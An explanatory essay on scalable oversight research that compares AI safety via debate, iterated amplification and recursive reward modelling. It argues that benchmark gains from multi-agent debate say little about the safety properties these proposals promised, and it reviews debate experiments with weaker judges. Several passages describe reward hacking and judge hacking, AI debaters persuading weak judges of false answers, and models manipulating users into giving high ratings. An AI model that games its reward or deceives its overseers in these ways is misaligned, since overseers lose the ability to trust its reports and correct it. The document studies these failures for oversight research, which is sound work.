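# Crediting AI Oversight Techniques: Better Performance versus the Promised Safety Property

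## What oversight proposals promise and what a performance gain can show

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to let a weaker overseer, whether a person or a small model, supervise a stronger AI system accurately. The need comes from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. This method fails when raters cannot tell good work from bad. In an example from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a million lines of very complicated code, and no human can reliably say whether the code does what the user wanted, whether the model answers questions about it honestly, or whether the code is safe to run.

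Several proposals for handling such cases date from 2018. Each included an argument that it would produce a safety property that went beyond good performance and was specific enough for a test to disprove. Researchers could not fully run the proposals with the models of the time. As parts became runnable, researchers often reported how much models' benchmark scores improved. Whether such a gain shows that the safety argument works, as readers can easily assume, depends on what safety property the proposal was meant to produce and on what else could have caused the gain.

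### Work that the overseer cannot check

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Their examples include economic policy, scientific research and the security of a large computer network. A person might judge the outcome after several years, from economic growth for instance, but a model learns very slowly from feedback that delayed. Developers therefore tend to substitute a short-term measure that correlates with what they want, such as user satisfaction. A model that optimises this measure hard enough may learn to make results look better than they are, or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

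Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting errors in it instead of doing the intended task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with an Atari experiment. The experimenters trained a reward model, which learns from human feedback to predict what people want, then froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Over time, the agent's score according to the reward model rose while its score in the actual game collapsed.

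Exploiting the errors of a judge, whether human or model, is called judge hacking. It has become a practical concern because in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) an AI judge supplies the reward, and that judge may be an older and weaker model than the one in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, detect it on mathematics problems by tracking how well the judge's verdicts agree with the correct answers. In a hacked run, the agreement falls while the reward keeps rising. This measurement requires ground-truth answers that the experimenters know and withhold from the judge, but nobody has such answers in the situations that motivate scalable oversight.

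### Three proposals from 2018

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models by having them argue. Two debaters, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information, and the game is zero-sum. The promise was that optimal play produces honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. This rests on the empirical claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

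For example, in a debate about where the judge should go on holiday, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to consider everything about every destination, because each debater has a reason to raise the most damaging point against the other.

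Irving and colleagues proved what an idealised version of debate can achieve. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. It can solve problems in NP if it checks a solution that someone else proposes, and problems in PSPACE if it judges an optimally played debate. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and mathematicians believe it is far larger than NP. One example is counting the primes below a huge number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and Bob names the half in which Alice's figure is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half until the judge has a single number to test.

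The proof assumes perfect play and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without error. Irving and colleagues stressed that practical models and human judges might not meet these assumptions. A judge may keep a prior belief whatever the arguments. They also conceded that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed later the same year, starts with a human expert and a model that answers at random. The expert splits a hard question into easier subquestions, passes these to copies of the model, and combines the replies into an answer. The model then learns to predict that answer directly. At first the replies are useless, so the model learns only what the expert can answer alone. The expert and the copies can then answer slightly harder questions together, the model learns to answer those, and the cycle repeats.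 The method promised a training signal for tasks beyond human scale that does not rely on a crude proxy. The way the expert divides the questions and weighs the replies implicitly defines a good answer, so the model should learn the expert's goal along with the skill. If all goes well, the final model approximates a very large team of copies of the expert.

In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, agents trained on simple tasks help the user evaluate agents trained on harder ones. Their hypothetical example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop to help the user give feedback. The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. It promises alignment through an argument that resembles a proof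 by induction. If the user can align the first agent, and each aligned agent makes the user good enough at evaluating the next, then every agent in the chain is aligned. Leike and colleagues acknowledged that small mistakes by one agent might lead to larger mistakes in the next, and they left open whether training could dampen these errors.

All three schemes ultimately need models that can discuss open-ended questions in ordinary language, and in 2018 dialogue models were still far from human performance. Irving and colleagues therefore tested debate on images of handwritten digits, using as the judge an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit in advance and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the honest player won on 88.9% of the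 images. The honest player won on only 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit.

Christiano and colleagues replaced the human expert with a hand-coded algorithm and used five toy problems, such as finding distances in a graph of 64 points. They wrote that realistic tasks might require a high-quality language model to imitate the expert. Leike and colleagues proposed a research direction and reported no experiment with the recursion.

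### Competitiveness and the safety property

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 outline *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the hope that a system will stay aligned with its user's interests while achieving state-of-the-art performance. This hope combines two promises. The first is competitiveness, which means that the method will not make models much worse, or much more expensive, than models trained without it. The second is the safety property, which concerns how the overseen system behaves.

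*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares proposals on both safety and competitiveness. The safety criteria are whether anyone would want a model that truly pursued the training objective (outer alignment) and whether training yields a model that pursues it (inner alignment). The competitiveness criteria are whether a leading team could carry out the training without losing its lead and whether the finished system would do the work people want from advanced AI. Hubinger warns against neglecting either side, since doing nothing is perfectly safe but helps nobody.

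| Proposal | Competitiveness | Safety property | What would count against the safety property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Debaters are about as strong as models trained with no safety measures | Honest debaters beat liars before a judge less able than either | False answers win more often as debaters outgrow the judge |
| Iterated amplification | Training is not much slower than training on correct answers | The model keeps to the human's goals on tasks no human can evaluate | Errors or foreign goals grow from round to round |
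| Recursive reward modelling | Agents cost no more and perform no worse than agents trained in other ways | Each agent acts as the user intends if its predecessor did | One agent's small mistakes become its successor's large ones |

A capability gain, an improvement in how well a model does a task whatever the cause, is evidence for competitiveness. Irving and colleagues worried that developers would be less likely to use debate if it made models weaker, and a safety property protects nobody if the method goes unused. People who report gains are therefore addressing a concern found in the proposals themselves.

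The two promises also overlap in places, and a score is evidence about safety to the extent that a failure of the safety property would have lowered it. In the toy experiments with amplification, the model had no correct answers to the full problems to learn from, yet it learned almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers, using roughly twice the computation per question. Its accuracy was partly a test of the safety argument, because compounding errors would have led to wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues saw only a slight loss of accuracy with each added level of recursion. But a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place and split every question as intended, and they wrote that the results don't show whether people can do the same with real tasks.

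### Partial and degenerate implementations

A partial implementation has some of a proposal's components and lacks others. Every experiment described so far is partial, which is fine because research usually starts this way. A degenerate implementation is a partial implementation that lacks the component on which the argument for the safety property depends. It may work very well as an engineering technique, but its successes are not evidence for the argument, because the argument never applied to it.

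To tell the two apart, we have to return to the argument for the technique and find the step that the safety property depends on. In debate, that step is training against an opponent, where each side gains by exposing the other's lies. The honesty is meant to come from this training, and Irving and colleagues noted that a trained model can simply state its answer when someone uses it, without debating. In what is usually called multi-agent debate, several copies of a model that haven't been trained this way compare answers and settle on one, so they converse without the incentive to expose lies. In amplification, the crucial step is the human's part in dividing questions and combining the replies, because the human's goals enter only there. A reasoning model that is rewarded through an automatic check of its final answer may also break a problem into steps, but its goal comes from the check.

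People can disagree about which component of debate the argument depends on. Someone might reasonably hold that a critic helps a judge even if no one trained the critic to win, and that this is already part of what debate promised. But that claim differs from the one made in 2018 and needs its own test.

### Measuring a gain

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers often report the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It is the share of the distance between a baseline score and a ceiling score that a method closes:

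PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the baseline is 60, the ceiling 80 and the method reaches 75, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A method that matches the baseline gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. Burns and colleagues used a weak model's accuracy as the baseline and the accuracy of a strong model trained on correct labels as the ceiling. They then measured how the same strong model performed when trained on the weak model's labels.

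Other researchers have since used different scores as the floor and ceiling when calculating performance gap recovered (PGR), and that choice affects how large a result seems. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with an AI judge and training with an automatic check against the correct answer (reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR), which came to about two percentage points of accuracy. With a floor of 79 and a ceiling of 80, a score of 79.75 gives a PGR of 0.75.

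The ratio also doesn't distinguish one kind of error from another. In the example with 60, 75 and 80, the missing five points might come from scattered mistakes or from answers the model has learned to give because the judge wrongly accepts them. The PGR is the same in both cases, but only the second is reward hacking, which could get worse with further training.

### How far a result should move belief

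Whether a failure of the safety property would have shown up in a score is a matter of degree, and a little arithmetic helps. The question to put to any result is how much likelier it is if the safety property holds than if it does not. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated belief:

belief after = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the belief before the result, a is the chance of the result if the property holds, and b is its chance if the property does not hold. The following table uses invented numbers for an observer who starts out 30% confident that a method has its promised safety property.

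| Invented result | Chance if the property holds | Chance if it does not | Belief if the result appears | Belief if it fails to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | 90% | 85% | 31% | 22% |
| Result that a failure of the property would usually prevent | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |

After the benchmark gain, the probability that the safety property holds is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.595), or about 0.31. The observer has learned almost nothing about safety, because the gain was likely whether or not the property holds. After the other result, the probability is 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14), or 0.60, even though that result was less likely than the benchmark gain to appear if the property holds.

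Repeated benchmark gains add only modest evidence. Ten independent gains would raise the observer's confidence from 30% to about 43%, and matching the single more telling result would take about 22. Benchmark gains are also rarely independent. If a method improves scores only because it spends more computation on each question, it will improve them on the next benchmark for the same reason.

Better controls can make a performance gain more informative. One such control is a matched-compute baseline, a simpler method with the same computing budget as the method under test. A gain over this baseline cannot come from extra computation alone, so it is less likely to appear if the safety argument is wrong. It may be only slightly less likely, because a method can use its budget well and still reward persuasive falsehoods.

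### Severe tests

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets out a related standard in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim passes a severe test only if it agrees with the data and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false. If a procedure was practically bound to find agreement whether or not the claim is true, Mayo calls this "bad evidence, no test". One of Mayo's examples is a Duke University model that was supposed to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy. Its developers had dropped over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best. When outside researchers kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

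In the table above, a test is more severe the less likely its result would be without the property. When that chance is 20%, a false claim would usually fail, but at 85% it would usually pass, which is little better than having no test.

A likelihood ratio is still not the same as severity, and Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, gives two reasons. One is selective reporting. Suppose researchers try five versions of a protocol and publish one that passed. Each version has the table's invented chances of passing, 70% if the property holds and 20% if it does not. A reader who takes the published pass at face value raises their belief that the property holds from 30% to 60%. But if the property does not hold, at least one of five independent attempts still passes 67% of the time, so the belief should be about 39% once all five attempts are considered. A ratio computed from the published result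 alone does not account for the other four.

The other reason is that the same evidence can count heavily against one alternative and barely at all against another. A single white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" against "all swans are black", but it does almost nothing to rule out 30% or 60%. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) draw a different lesson from this example in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*. They argue that nobody can say how stringent a test is until the competing claims are specified, and that Bayesians can value severity when they design an experiment, because specific and risky predictions increase the evidence it is likely to yield. Mayo replies that valuing severity at the design stage doesn't change the verdict once the data are in, however carelessly the test was run.

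Evaluating oversight methods doesn't require settling that dispute, but both of Mayo's warnings apply. It matters how many prompts, protocols and judges the experimenters tried before choosing the ones they reported. It also matters which failures "the property does not hold" includes. Debate might fail outright, with liars winning half the time. It might fail only on questions where the judge holds a stubborn prior belief. Or honest debaters might win when both debaters are slightly stronger than the judge, but lose when both are much stronger. An experiment with a small gap in ability between debaters and judge can show that the first failure is very unlikely without changing the probability of the last.

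## Several models discussing an answer: multi-agent debate

By 2023 chatbots could discuss open-ended questions, and multi-agent debate became popular. In this method, copies of a model compare answers and settle on one. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues introduced the version that many later studies follow. They wanted to make models' answers more accurate.

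### The procedure and its first results

Each copy, or agent, first answers the question independently. It then receives the other agents' answers and reasoning, with instructions to use them as additional advice and give an updated answer. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. They usually converge on one answer, and if they do not, the majority answer becomes the final answer.

In one example, the agents must find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent gets the equations wrong and answers 225. Another calculates 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After receiving this solution, the first agent corrects the number of rubies but still gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. One round later, it changes its answer to 595.

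Du and colleagues mostly used two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. On 100 arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% with debate. It rose from 77.0% to 85.0% on 100 school word problems from the benchmark GSM8K, and from 63.9% to 71.1% on 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one.

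A simple majority vote among three agents, with no discussion, scored 69.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on GSM8K. The vote therefore achieved half of debate's gain on GSM8K, and the remaining four points are about as large as the margin of error on either score. Debate also had an advantage because it used at least six responses per question, while the vote used three. On arithmetic, though, debate scored far higher than the vote.

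Du and colleagues claimed better reasoning and factual accuracy, and made no claim about supervising stronger systems. They named the 2018 proposal as the most similar earlier work but noted that, in contrast to their method, it has humans assess the debates and determine safety. They also acknowledged that agents sometimes converge on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it.

### Which components are missing

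Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, writes that debate among models serves "two related but distinct purposes": overseeing models and producing better answers. The procedures for the two purposes share almost nothing except the exchange of arguments.

| Component | Debate as an oversight proposal | Multi-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge less able than the debaters | The agents themselves, by agreement or majority |
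| Incentives | Zero-sum: one debater wins only if the other loses | None: a prompt asks each agent to treat the others' answers as advice |
| Training | The judge's verdicts reward or penalise the debaters | None: the agents are existing models, used as they are |
| Intended result | Honest answers to questions the judge could not settle alone | More accurate answers |

Multi-agent debate has no weaker judge, so it cannot show whether someone who cannot solve a problem can still tell which side is right. It also lacks the training that *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) argues could make models honest if the rules of the debate reward honesty.

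Du and colleagues suggested using the agents' final answers as training data. A model trained that way would learn to reproduce the group's consensus, without any verdict from a judge.

Prompting models to disagree is a poor substitute for training them against an opponent. According to *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), prompting can approximate debate, but the full protocol requires a training objective that gives the two sides adversarial incentives. Qian's experiment illustrates how little a hostile prompt may achieve. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile at each turn. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in more than 90% of comparisons, the models ended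 with the option they had started with. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed theirs.

### Voting and the martingale argument

Multi-agent debate could raise accuracy because the agents discuss the question, or just because there are several of them. To separate these effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, took a majority vote over the answers that five agents gave before seeing one another's, and compared it with nine variants of debate on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best debate variant and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4% respectively.

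A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, where a single agent scored 75.7%, the best debate 94.0% and the vote 94.3%. But debate beat the vote on medical exam questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the agents had different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist.

Choi and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that discussion alone should not be expected to help. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight. When it sees a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight. Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. A peer with the same belief gives the correct answer with probability 0.6, which raises the agent's own chance of being right to 4/6. Otherwise the peer gives the wrong answer, and the agent's chance falls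 to 3/6. On average, the agent's chance of being right after the exchange is:

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. Discussion can move an agent towards the truth or away from it, but the average change is zero.

Voting does help in this model. If five independent agents choose between two answers and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. Discussion can weaken this effect, because agents that copy one another no longer make independent mistakes. The majority vote can then become less accurate even though the average agent is as accurate as before.

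The proof assumes that an agent's peers are on average as likely to be right as the agent is, which is natural for copies of one model. It also assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments behind them. Debate is supposed to work because sound arguments persuade more than unsound ones, but the second assumption excludes this effect, so the theorem cannot show that arguments never help. The evidence that they rarely helped in these experiments comes from measurement. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of the five agents stayed nearly flat from round to round.

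The experimenters then biased the debate towards correct answers by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. In one variant, this raised accuracy after five rounds from 70.8% to 82.9%. This only works if the experimenters already know the answers. A practical version, in which agents lean towards the previous round's majority, reached about 76% after two rounds, slightly below the plain vote.

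### Controls with equal budgets

A vote over five initial answers takes less compute than a debate that begins with the same five, so debate lost despite using more compute. Other researchers have compared the two using equal numbers of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested 23 small models in September 2026. It used small models because the strongest ones leave little room for improvement on these benchmarks. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers.

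Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. It had no advantage over the nine-answer vote on GSM8K or MMLU, and it scored 2.3 points lower than the vote on CommonsenseQA. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process), because the agents reread one another's answers in every round.

Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote such long chains of reasoning that the transcript filled their context window, the limit on how much text a model can process at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points before the researchers enlarged the window and by 0.1 afterwards. Earlier studies that found debate harmful may have had the same problem.

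In *PACE* (November 2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine published studies of multi-agent systems, including that of Choi and colleagues. On average, the systems scored 4.2 points below baselines that either voted over several answers or worked under a matched budget. Another comparison in the audit favoured the multi-agent systems by 2.0 points. Six of the nine studies were themselves sceptical audits, so the average does not represent the whole literature.

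Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Debate scored 56.7%, and voting with the same number of tokens scored an estimated 58.1%. Given the uncertainty in these results, debate could still have a small advantage, but an advantage of more than 3.5 points is unlikely.

### When discussion hurts and when it helps

Discussion sometimes makes a group less accurate than its members' initial vote. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten groupings of three models of different strength. On CommonsenseQA, all ten did worse after discussion. On MMLU, a group of one Llama model and two weaker Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. But the same group gained 3.8 points on GSM8K, and a group with one copy each of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral gained 5.6 points on MMLU. The researchers found that models often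 gave up correct answers to agree with their peers.

Larger groups have this problem too. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that agents in teams of ten identical models adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst case, the team's vote was wrong on 32% of problems even though at least one member had given the correct answer. Agents that only reconsidered their own answers did as well or better with less than half the tokens. A false consensus can also be unanimous, which can make it look convincing. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test, all five agents ended up agreeing on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

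Other results favour discussion. Ferreira and colleagues found that teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong initial majorities, against 42.9% for teams of identical models. Across their debates, agents switched from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Debate therefore made the agents more accurate, but voting over the same mix of models did about one point better than debate.

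Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, studied which questions benefit from debate. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require combining several facts, with the same output limit for debate and for a vote over three answers. Debate scored 43.7% and the vote 40.3%, although debate used more of its limit. Debate corrected 16 errors and introduced 2 when the three initial answers all differed, but corrected 17 and introduced 18 when they agreed. It was the best method in only one of the four combinations of model and benchmark they tested. On GSM8K, the same Llama model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with voting.

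A formula from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi helps to explain how discussion can correct many errors and still do harm. Let p be the share of agents who are right, c the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer in a round, and s the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. The expected change in the share who are right is:

change = (1 − p) × c − p × s

Suppose that one round of debate corrects 30% of the agents that start out wrong (c) and misleads 10% of those that start out right (s). If half the agents start out right, accuracy rises by 10 points. If 90% start out right, accuracy falls by 6 points, because few agents are left to correct and many can be misled. The break-even point is c / (c + s), or 75%. This formula is a simplification because it assumes that c and s don't depend on how many peers are right, whereas agents tend to follow the majority.

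Discussion can help more when agents know different things. If they all receive the same prompt, their messages cannot add evidence to it, though they may still help a model use the evidence it has. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore built puzzles in which each of five agents saw only some of the clues. Debate solved 18.2% of them, and a vote using nearly the same amount of compute solved 1.0%. But random guessing would have solved 25%, and a single model with all the clues solved 92.5%. The agents rarely told one another everything they knew.

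### Confusion between the two kinds of debate

Because the two techniques share a name, readers can mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other. The clearest example is in *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of alignment research. It cites both Du and colleagues and the 2018 proposal as sources for debate, which it describes as a "promising scalable oversight paradigm" with a human judge. It then states that "Recent works demonstrate the effectiveness of debate in LLMs", and the first it describes is by Du and colleagues, whose procedure has no human judge.

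Other examples are milder. Another survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), lists the work of Du and colleagues among "practical examples of debate" in its section on debate as oversight, but adds that the agents' convergence does not guarantee accuracy. A LessWrong forum post, *Arguing for the Truth*, explains the oversight proposal and then introduces the work of Du and colleagues with "Building on this foundation". A paper about recommender systems, *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (2025), makes the reverse mistake by counting the 2018 proposal among methods that improve reasoning and factuality.

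Clear examples of treating better performance as evidence of the safety property are rare. Even the first survey does not say that higher benchmark scores show that honest debaters beat liars. Researchers who study multi-agent debate, such as Qian, often distinguish it from debate as an oversight technique. Wynn and colleagues note that some people call the newer technique "multi-agent deliberation" instead.

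### Why a robust gain would leave the safety property untested

If a future version of multi-agent debate beat every vote with the same budget by ten points, the result would be useful and would show that discussion improves answers. By the likelihood test, though, it should hardly change anyone's confidence in the safety property promised in 2018. An experiment can reveal a failure of that property only if a debater has a reason to lie and there is a weaker judge to deceive. Multi-agent debate has neither, so the failure could not occur and lower the score.

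The corrected majorities are some evidence that models can find flaws in one another's reasoning, which is one thing the debate proposal depends on. But the flaws in these experiments are mistakes made by models that were asked to answer correctly. Training a debater to win could select for errors that a judge fails to notice, and those may be much harder to expose. The agent that accepts a correction is also often about as capable as the agent that offers it, so its success is little evidence of how well a judge would do on a problem it could not have solved itself.

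For the same reasons, the disappointing results are weak evidence against debate as oversight. An agent in multi-agent debate faces no penalty for abandoning a correct answer to agree with its peers, whereas a debater in the 2018 scheme would lose the game. It would be a mistake to reject the oversight proposal because multi-agent debate performs worse than voting, just as it would be to accept the proposal because of the gains in 2023.

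## Debate before a weaker judge

Unlike multi-agent debate, some experiments include a weaker judge and a debater with a reason to lie. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a weaker model or a person reads the arguments and picks an answer. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it. Most of these experiments prompt existing models to argue and do not train them to win. They can show whether a weaker judge can tell a true case from a false one, but not what kind of debater training would produce.

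### The experiment and its baselines

In the standard version, the experimenters take a question with one correct and one incorrect answer and assign one answer to each debater. The debaters argue for a fixed number of rounds, often three, and can respond to each other's arguments. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer.

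That number means little without a comparison. The simplest baseline is the same judge answering alone, and a method that cannot beat it adds nothing. If the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, researchers may also test the judge with access to the document, which gives a ceiling.

The other common baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this resembles ordinary chatbot use, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. In earlier experiments with human consultants, judges often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

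Experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, and in those cases the judge doesn't hear the case for the right one. A debate judge always hears it, so consultancy is easy to beat. Open consultancy is a fairer baseline because the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

### Hidden evidence and visible problems

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate made judges much more accurate on a reading comprehension task. The debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not. They could quote from it, and a tool told the judge whether each quotation matched the text. AI judges answered 48% of questions correctly on their own, 54% with a consultant and 76% with a debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88% in the same conditions. An AI judge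 that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 62% of the gap between judging alone and judging with the story.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because the selection helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. More persuasive consultants, however, made judges less accurate. The debate result supports the 2018 proposal's central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the experiment could easily have counted against it. But the researchers limited their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to notice.

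Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and graduate-level science. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all of them. On text questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, GPT-3.5 judged slightly better with debate than alone, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Debate made two judges less accurate: Gemma 7B, the weakest, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model that also played the debaters. Stronger debaters still made judges a little more accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than in the story experiment.

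The same researchers found that judges in open consultancy were as easily convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. Such a judge would reward a model's mistakes as readily as its successes. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges rejected wrong answers far more often, though they also rejected some right ones. Overall accuracy does not show this difference between the two setups.

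A judge may need help because it has not seen the evidence or because it cannot assess the reasoning. If the judge has not read the story, a verified quotation can supply the fact it lacks. A judge that has read a whole proof and still cannot tell whether it is valid needs more skill, since it already has all the facts. If one debater says that line 14 is wrong and the other defends it, the judge must settle a smaller version of the question it could not answer before, so debate helps only if that smaller question is easier.

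*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls hidden information a poor proxy for a gap in capability. The two are not entirely distinct, since some reasoning errors leave evidence that is almost as easy to check as a quotation. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace what the program does with that input.

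### A critic that may agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) returns to problems that the judge can see in full. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees with the solution and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, which works the same way without the critic. The problems are 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids.

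The researchers scored judges by macro-F1 because consultancy tends to make judges approve too many solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of them the judge recognises with how often it is right when it calls a solution correct. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct and a judge approves every one, its accuracy is 60.8% but its macro-F1 is only 37.8%, because it catches no errors.

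| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate | Correct verdicts that the judge checked for itself, consultancy and debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% and 91% |
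| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

Debate therefore produced gains of about 7 to 16 points for three pairs and none for the other two. In those three pairs, judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, since approving a wrong solution rewards the model for producing it.

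Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when both the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairs. Their critics judged solutions about as well as the judges did without a critic, and the judges did less checking of their own when they had a critic.

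All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage cannot explain why only three pairs benefited. The proposed explanation fits the results better, but it comes from only five pairs. In each pair, the two conditions were either both met or both unmet, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The 2018 theory relies heavily on replies to narrow a large disagreement to a point that the judge can check, but that process did not produce these gains. Extra computation is also an unlikely cause, at least on code, where adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap with debate. The researchers did not run this control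 on the puzzles.

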